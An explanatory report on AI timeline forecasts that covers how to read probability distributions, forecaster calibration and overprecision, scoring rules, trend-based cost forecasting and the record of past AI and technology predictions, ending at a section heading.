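# How much confidence to place in AI timelines: calibration, model uncertainty and planning with compute forecasts

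## What is an AI timeline estimate, and what does it mean to hold one loosely?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI companies, academics, forecasting websites and small research groups publish them, and governments, funders and people choosing a career use them to judge how long they have to prepare. The estimates vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his middle estimate for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord compares these two views in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, and argues that most people should adopt neither.

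Amodei and Erdil are predicting slightly different things, though, and neither man's year fully describes what he believes. A complete timeline is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% across all the possible arrival dates and "never". A single year summarizes that distribution, and there is more than one way to choose it.

### Reading a distribution

A timeline's *milestone* is the event whose date it estimates. Comparing two forecasters' years is of little use unless they mean the same milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses several, including two that appear in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An *automated coder* is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as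 good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Years may pass between the two, so a forecaster can predict the first for 2028 and the second for 2030 without contradicting herself.

Once the milestone is fixed, a few figures describe most of the distribution. The *mode* is the most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The *80% interval* runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. This leaves a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval and a 10% chance that it happens after it or never.

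*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 80% intervals on fifty questions, about forty should contain the true answer. If only twenty-five do, her intervals were too narrow, a fault known as overprecision. If all fifty do, they were probably too wide. Judging calibration takes many questions, and a given AI milestone arrives only once. An arrival in the last tenth of her distribution isn't enough to show that she was miscalibrated, because she had given that a 10% chance.

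### One forecast, worked through

Kokotajlo is a good test case because he is known for early dates and for the fast scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Ord's Forethought essay reproduces Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

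In ten of a hundred equally likely futures, the milestone arrives by some date in 2027. The count rises to 27 by the end of 2028, reaches 50 during 2030, and does not reach 90 until after 2050. The curve is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can arrive. The long right-hand tail is why the median falls later than the mode.

The most likely year is a poor summary of the distribution, because even that year has less than a one in five chance of being right. Ord splits the distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The cumulative probability reaches 10% at some date in 2027, which leaves at most about 18% for 2028, the most likely year.

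The median does better, but Ord points out that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five". They will miss the 10% chance that Kokotajlo put on arrival within a year and the 10% he put beyond 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker who grasps the curve and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this conclusion undersells the information in the curve but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

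Confusing the mode with the median has already caused trouble. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later, but by then people had come to see 2027 as their prediction. When the group published a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with new figures based on medians and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* addressed the confusion. Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers' comparison didn't measure that change.

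Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but more spread. It is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (had goals at odds with ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Counting from 2026, the two distributions compare as follows.

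| | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | about 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | after 2050 | about 2126 |

The medians are eight years apart, but both men consider every year from 2029 to 2050 a credible arrival date. Some of the gap may come from their different milestones, since an AI could match the experts for a while before the pace of science doubled. We can't tell from the two curves alone how much of the gap is real disagreement.

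Kokotajlo no longer holds this distribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which he co-wrote, puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. His earlier curve gave a 27% chance by a date a full year later.

### What forecasters build the dates from

Forecasters base curves like these partly on judgement and partly on quantities that have grown fairly steadily. They project those quantities forward until they reach a level that seems high enough for the milestone.

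*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. *Effective compute* multiplies that number by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, and base-year methods would have needed ten times as many to reach the same score on some measure of ability. The model's effective compute is then 10^27. Effective compute is therefore only as well defined as the measure of ability used. The AI Futures Project concedes this, and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly fraught.

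A *time horizon* measures ability more directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the system's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

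METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. Extending the trend to months or years of human work goes well beyond what METR has measured.

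### Where the uncertainty comes from

More data would narrow some of the spread in a timeline and leave the rest untouched, because it has four different sources.

People may disagree about what counts as the arrival of human-level AI. Ord compares its approach to hikers climbing into a cloud, who are plainly below it in the morning and plainly inside it later but can't name the step at which they entered. He thinks it is already getting misty, since a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he would set the bar higher. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several meanings of a timeline, including the time until a system with some capability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be far apart, and measuring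 chips or benchmarks can't settle which one to use, because that is a choice of definition.

*Parameter uncertainty* is not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model. A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows its effect. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x at present, 20x when the automated coder arrives, and five months per doubling. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The same equation gives November 2027 with the 3.5-month doubling time that the paper derives from surveys of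 Anthropic's staff, and spring 2030 with a five-month doubling time and a present uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound.

*Model uncertainty* is the possibility that the equation has the wrong form or leaves out something important. Trying other parameter values will not reveal this. One remedy is to widen the result by hand. The August model's output was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

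In November METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to imply that AI was by then speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August model distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, and the 1.7 is itself an estimate, but they concluded that the model had been wrong and looked for the error.

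The remaining source is what people will choose to do. Governments or companies could deliberately slow AI development, and Amodei has called for the leading laboratories to do so. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had been unclear about this, because its published material implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now forecasts development at the fastest technically feasible pace. The 35–65% from November is therefore not the chance that such AI will exist before 2028. A reader who starts from the middle of that range and sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule out arrival by then would lower the estimate from 50% to about 37%.

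### Holding an estimate loosely

To hold a timeline loosely is to have three habits, which do not always go together.

Holding a timeline estimate loosely partly means keeping the range as wide as the evidence warrants. Ord favours a broad range mainly because well-informed people continue to disagree. A wide range still needs specific probabilities, which "it could come at any time" lacks. Kokotajlo's range covered more than two decades but included a 10% chance within about a year, a figure that others could bet against, plan around or hold against him afterwards.

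Holding an estimate loosely also means being ready to revise it, which a person can fail to do even with a very wide range. The AI Futures Project's reconstruction puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI in 2018 at around 2070. By late 2020 it was 2030, by the end of 2022 it was 2027, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. It then moved earlier again. We should expect someone who follows the evidence to move in both directions, though these dates don't show that each move was the right size. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions of November 2026 went the right way, but he worries that some people overreacted and complains that many of them should have moved months before.

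The last habit is to make plans that don't depend on a single arrival date. A forecaster can keep a wide distribution, revise it every quarter and still plan only for the median. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is not a good one if it assumes more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it assumes arrival in 2027 and has no fallback if that doesn't happen. Ord likewise wants hedges against early arrival alongside projects that take years to produce results.

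None of this is a reason to withhold numbers, though there is a respectable case for distrusting some of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reissued in 2026, argues that a probability carries no authority by itself and may be only a guess. But the essay is about the probability of human extinction, and it says that quantifying forecasts is generally good. Arrival dates have at least some measured trends behind them. Those trends give less support to dates further out in the tail, and a forecaster who admits this has more reason to show her numbers, so that others can see which parts are judgement.

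Holding a timeline loosely does not mean assuming that AI is far off. Recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting progress to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Eighteen months is a short period, and faster progress on benchmarks does not fix an arrival date, but the result does not support treating "uncertain" as "later". Ord compares that mistake to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it will not because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Ord's own distribution, with its median of 2038, has about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years.

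## How often have forecasters' ranges and past technology forecasts missed?

A forecaster who gives an 80% interval for when some kind of AI will arrive is estimating how wrong she could be. Psychologists have tested that kind of judgement for decades, mostly with quiz questions, and have found that people's ranges are much too narrow. Old forecasts of other technologies cover longer periods and are more directly relevant to AI, but researchers have found them very hard to score.

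### Ranges on quiz questions

Researchers usually test people's ranges by asking for facts that most people know only roughly, such as the length of the Nile. Participants give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, reviewed such studies and reported that the 90% ranges contained the answer less than half the time.

One source for that figure is Alpert and Raiffa (1982), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. They wanted to know how well untrained people can assign probabilities to quantities they don't know. Analysts who advise on big decisions often have to ask managers and experts for such judgements.

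*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) examined why people's ranges miss too often. Participants gave ranges for quantities such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and those ranges contained the answer far less often than the participants had claimed. Participants were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers. The main cause was that people's ranges were systematically too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Inconsistent widths also contributed. Ranges that have the right width on average, but are too narrow on some questions and too wide on others, still miss too often because the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain.

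That figure fits the hit rates. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width will contain the true value about 49% of the time.

Moore and Healy distinguish this fault, overprecision, from two others also called overconfidence, which are overestimating how well you have done and overrating yourself against other people. They gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University eighteen ten-question quizzes and asked them to put a probability on each possible score from 0 to 10. On the hard quizzes, participants averaged 0.71 correct answers and thought they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and thought they had 8.64, so they underestimated their scores instead. Overprecision seems to be more persistent than the other two faults. In the earlier studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, changing how researchers asked the question changed the amount of overprecision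 but did not produce ranges that were too wide.

For AI timelines, this means we can't judge whether a forecaster's range is wide enough by whether she leans early or late, since enthusiasts and sceptics can both be overconfident.

We should not expect expertise to solve this problem either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego the same questions. Some questions were about the IT industry and some about the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as the novices' ranges did. If AI researchers behave the same way, we should give their medians more weight than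 an outsider's but still doubt that their ranges are wide enough.

### Asking for the range differently

Some ways of asking experts for a range produce less overconfidence than others. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, and then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 20.3, so the method probably didn't remove all overconfidence, though the researchers considered it a large improvement on earlier results.

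In his dissertation, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each. He found that this method reduced overprecision and sometimes removed it. Someone forecasting AI timelines this way would have to give a probability for "after 2050 or never" as well as for the next few years, which would make the late outcomes harder to overlook.

But writing down a full distribution doesn't always make people less overconfident. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences and then say, or bet on, how confident they were. People who had first written down a whole distribution were usually more overconfident, contrary to what the researchers expected, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons measured confidence in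 a particular prediction, while Haran measured the width of ranges, so both results can be right. Writing down a distribution might give a forecaster a better range but also make her more confident in the year she thinks most likely.

The psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any formula will fix the problem reliably. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he calls the problem psychological and says psychological manipulations might help a lot.

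### How to score a range

Counting hits is a poor way to judge a single range, since a forecaster can guarantee a hit by making the range wide enough. The *interval score* penalizes both width and misses, so lower is better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus 10 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it.

Suppose one forecaster gives 2027–2031 and another gives 2027–2050. If AI reaches the milestone in 2035, the first range, which is 4 years wide, misses by 4 years and scores 4 + 10 × 4 = 44. The second range contains 2035, so it scores only its width, 23.

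| Arrival | Score of 2027–2031 | Score of 2027–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4 | 23 |
| 2035 | 44 | 23 |

The multiplier of 10 gives the forecaster a reason to report what she believes. If she moves the upper end of her range one year later, she loses 1 point for the extra width whatever happens, but saves 10 points if the milestone comes after the new end date. The move is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. She does best by ending her range at the date after which she gives the milestone exactly a 10% chance of arriving, and the same reasoning sets the lower end. For a 90% range, which leaves 5% on each side, the multiplier is 20.

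One outcome doesn't show whose range was better justified. If 2029 and 2035 were the only possible dates, the wide range would have the better expected score only if 2035 were more than 47.5% likely. Yet an arrival in 2035 would make the first forecaster look foolish even if that date had been only 20% likely.

This score is also harder to apply to AI timelines than to quiz questions. Kokotajlo's 80% interval from early 2026 ended "after 2050" rather than in a specific year, so nobody can compute its width. Worse, the milestone may never arrive, in which case the size of the miss has no limit. It is often easier to score the probability a forecaster gives to arrival by a fixed date.

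The *Brier score* is the usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo's 27% probability that AI will reach his milestone by the end of 2028 will score 0.73² = 0.53 if it does and 0.27² = 0.07 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

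The *logarithmic score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, and a log score of 4.6. If she gives it 0%, her log score is infinite. Both scores, like the interval score, are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating a probability she does not believe.

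The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who answers every question with the historical average will be well calibrated but of little use, because she hasn't said which events are more likely than others.

### Training, and accuracy over longer horizons

Training can help with this sort of forecast. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course of less than an hour over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain was small, but it held up in every year, which is impressive for so short a course. The tournaments used dated yes-or-no questions, so the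 result doesn't show that an hour of training would give anyone a well-judged range for an event decades away.

Most of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's entry in those tournaments, looked only one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at putting more than 50% on the right answer. The project's best performers, whom it called superforecasters, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, though he says nobody can know from a single year.

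Tetlock also has data on much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and other well-informed forecasters to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. He and his colleagues scored the forecasts after 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers forecasts made 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

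Experts on nuclear proliferation forecast better than non-experts, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, they easily beat a rule that always predicted no change. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders.

Errors grew the further ahead people forecast. Each additional year added about 0.002 to the Brier score for nuclear proliferation and 0.005 for borders, so going from 5 years to 25 added about 0.04 and 0.10 respectively. Some of this increase is because the events become less rare over longer periods, which makes them harder for anyone to forecast.

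The result is encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects, on which change was uncommon, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI has changed quickly since 2020. The groups were also small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and everyone answered quickly on a coarse scale, with zero making up 65% of all answers. The study is good evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years out, but rather weak evidence about how accurately anyone can forecast AI.

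The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but, at least over five years, underestimated how often borders would change.

Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63.4%. AI forecasters can check their own timelines for this error. A steady 5% chance of arrival each year implies a 64% chance within twenty years, so a forecaster who gives 5% a year but only 30% within twenty years has at least one estimate wrong.

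### What became of old technology forecasts

The best-known list of old technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named one hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists review the list, and they judged fewer than 50 of the forecasts to be both good and timely.

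Any sensible reading of "very likely" implies a probability of at least 50%, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, at least by the panel's standard. Their accuracy also varied greatly across the nine fields into which Albright grouped the innovations. Computers and communication had by far the best record, with about 80% of forecasts right.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar overall rate for an earlier period. Fewer than half of the American predictions he checked had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped little if at all, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves. This matters for AI timelines because some forecasters define their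 milestone by an ability, such as matching top experts, and others by an effect, such as doubling the rate of scientific progress.

Whether past forecasts predicted too much or too little change depended a good deal on the field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, imagines a writer in 1966 who projects forward the pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living. That writer would have expected far more change than occurred, as Kahn's institute did, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay's examples of forecasts that had failed by 1998 include undersea colonies, ocean mining and automated department stores, which engineers could have built but customers did not want. A forecaster can correctly predict what a technology will be able to do and still expect its use decades too early.

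Computing is the closest of these fields to AI, and its 1960s forecasts were more accurate than those in the other fields. The ones that missed tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. These records therefore don't support a general rule that technology arrives later than forecasters expect.

Some later assessments found forecasts to be more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". But they scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the target date, and military technology may be unusually predictable because armed forces plan and pay for it far ahead.

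Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, wanted a fairer test of people who had forecast things resembling advances in AI, so he asked the firm Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Choosing writers famous for their science fiction reduced the risk of picking people who were famous for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reported that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". This result is a reason not to dismiss long-range technology forecasts altogether, but it can't be used to decide how wide a forecast's range should be.

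### Why most of these records are hard to use

Muehlhauser looked for a large, varied set of forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and reliably scored, but did not find one. His main complaint is that most such forecasts are too vague to score. Some were precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast that automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to score, because it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well only in IQ tests. Another forecast from 1964 predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

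Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, even in their precise forecasts. Without that, a hit rate can't show how well calibrated they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. A hit rate also doesn't show how hard the questions were, because there is seldom a simple forecast, such as an extended trend, to compare it with.

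Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, approached Fye and colleagues, whose large 2013 study he thought had a particularly transparent method, and commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts. The follow-up, Mullins (2018), treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year. This lets a scorer count a forecast as "approximately correct", but it can change what the forecast meant. For example, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was about efficiency in that year, not about when the average would first reach 27. Muehlhauser found the random-guess baselines in both studies unconvincing and advises against drawing any major conclusions from Mullins, though he thinks the collected forecasts would be worth scoring again by other methods.

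The hit rates of "under half" and "respectably high" can't be compared directly, because different scorers applied different standards to forecasts of different difficulty. The difference between fields in Albright's study is the most reliable finding, because a single panel scored a single list of forecasts.

### Forecasting from a trend

Cost records avoid most of these problems because prices were written down at the time. A researcher can pick a past date, make a forecast using only the prices up to then, and compare it with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used this method, called *hindcasting*, in *How predictable is technological progress?* to find out how quickly trend forecasts become inaccurate.

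The model uses the logarithm of a technology's cost, so a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the log cost changes by a constant trend μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If the cost is unexpectedly high one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the trend and extends it for τ years.

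Her forecast can fail for two reasons. New shocks pile up over the τ years, and they add K²τ to the variance of her error. She also has the trend slightly wrong, because she estimated it from m noisy changes. The variance of that estimate is K²/m. Extending the trend for τ years multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Together these give

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data and a ten-year forecast, both terms equal 10, so half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend. That share is a third for a five-year forecast and two-thirds for a twenty-year one. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of its variance comes from not knowing the trend well, even if the trend itself doesn't change.

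The forecaster also has to estimate K, so Farmer and Lafond's exact formula divides the squared error by the estimated K². The expected value of the result is (τ + τ²/m) multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The last factor is 9/7, or about 1.29, with ten years of data and 2 with five years.

For example, the price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with K equal to 0.15. At m = 10 and τ = 10, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √20 = 0.67 in the log price. An error of one standard deviation therefore leaves the price at about half or twice the forecast. That equals 6.7 years of average progress. Computer memory prices were noisier, with a K of 0.38, but they fell so much faster (0.45 a year in log terms) that one standard deviation equals only 3.8 years of average progress.

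Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Using six years of prices at a time, they made all 8,212 forecasts that the records allowed and tested the formula on the 6,391 forecasts of twenty years or less. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

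They settled on the explanation that shocks come in runs, so a bad year tends to follow another bad year. They added a single number for this correlation and set it to 0.63 to fit the size of the errors. The model then matched the errors at nearly all horizons from one year to twenty, which one adjustable number could easily have failed to do.

The correction makes a large difference to a forecast's tails. Using 33 years of prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If they had used the same trend and yearly noise but treated each year's shock as independent, they would have estimated only about 1%, understating the risk by a factor of roughly four.

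The hindcasts may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which trends to leave out. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, although fewer records were long enough to test this.

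A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), applies the same test to forecasts that link a technology's cost to the total amount produced. These forecasts use the true figures for future production, because the test is of the method itself. A real forecaster would have to predict production too. Similarly, anyone who derives AI capability from future computing power must also forecast the computing power.

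Experts don't obviously do better than these trends. American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond also compared their solar forecast with two studies in which experts gave probabilities. In one, the experts' ranges looked narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's, although those experts were forecasting the whole cost of solar electricity and not just the panels. In the other, the probabilities were broadly similar. Farmer and Lafond would use expert opinion alongside trend models, which have the advantage that their users know how large past errors have been.

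### Does any of this apply to a one-off event?

None of these hit rates applies directly to AI timelines, because a given kind of AI arrives only once, and predicting its arrival is different from answering a quiz question or forecasting a price. Still, some of the evidence transfers better than the rest.

Overprecision probably affects AI forecasters too, since it has been found in both students and professionals, on subjects they know and subjects they don't. Suppose a researcher gives 2029–2035 as her 80% range after a few minutes' thought. Widening it by a factor of 2.5, Soll and Klayman's worst case, would turn six years into fifteen, or roughly 2028–2043. But this correction is for unaided judgement. Halstead had already widened his model's output by hand, and Ord's interval is nearly a century wide. Widening Ord's range by another factor of 2.5 would correct for overprecision twice,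 and the interval score would add a penalty for every extra year.

The experiments don't show which end of a range to extend. The failed forecasts of undersea colonies are a reason to extend the late end, but forecasters in the 1960s underestimated progress in computing, which is a reason to extend the early end as well.

Farmer and Lafond's formula is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in forecasting a measured quantity and assumes that the process behind it doesn't change. An AI forecaster must also guess what level of that quantity is enough for the milestone. Suppose AI progress behaved like the price of computer memory, and the forecaster's guess had a standard deviation of a factor of ten. That is equivalent to about 5.1 years of progress, compared with the 3.8 years from the formula. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard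 deviation is √(5.1² + 3.8²), or about 6.4 years. More years of data on the trend would reduce only the 3.8-year error.

A forecaster will usually have made dozens of shorter-range forecasts that others can score before the milestone arrives. Tetlock and colleagues offer some support for looking at those scores. They found that accuracy fell more slowly as forecasts reached further ahead on nuclear proliferation, where experts already had an advantage in short-range forecasts, than on borders, where they had none. Two subjects are weak evidence for a general rule, but a forecaster's record on AI questions that have already resolved is still worth checking before trusting her probabilities for the 2040s.

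## How well have forecasts about AI done, and how much do they depend on the wording of the question?

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for about sixty years, and some of the predicted dates have passed. The best-remembered early predictions were decades too soon. Since about 2021, forecasters answering precise questions about AI have mostly underestimated progress. The wording of the question matters at least as much as either kind of error. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median date differs by more than fifty years depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

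### Dates that came too early

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics have quoted him ever since, often with the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 95 predictions. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older ones that had already failed.

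Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made a mistake in comparing experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The correction doesn't affect the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years, because that finding doesn't depend on separating experts from non-experts.

That cluster mostly consists of predictions by people who chose to announce a date, and they may not be typical. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more. That meant 2022 at the earliest, so their forecasts did not fail as Simon's did. Michie's poll covered roughly ten times as many people as the well-known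 public predictions from before 1980, yet Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count it as one prediction. The belief that early AI researchers all expected success within a generation is based on the predictions of rather few people.

A forecast that always puts AI twenty years away can be reasonable, so the joke about such forecasts is a better criticism of people like Simon, who gave a deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has still not arrived after twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so her median is twenty years away. Until AI arrives or she learns something that changes the 3.4%, her median will stay twenty years away.

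The recent surveys don't follow the pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published machine learning researchers in four rounds since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the median forecasts for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. If respondents had kept to one date throughout, the wait would have shrunk by eight years, but it shrank by 27. The latest median falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, but the 2016 median was well outside it.

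Some forecasts still expect progress too soon. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario.

### Progress that came sooner than forecast

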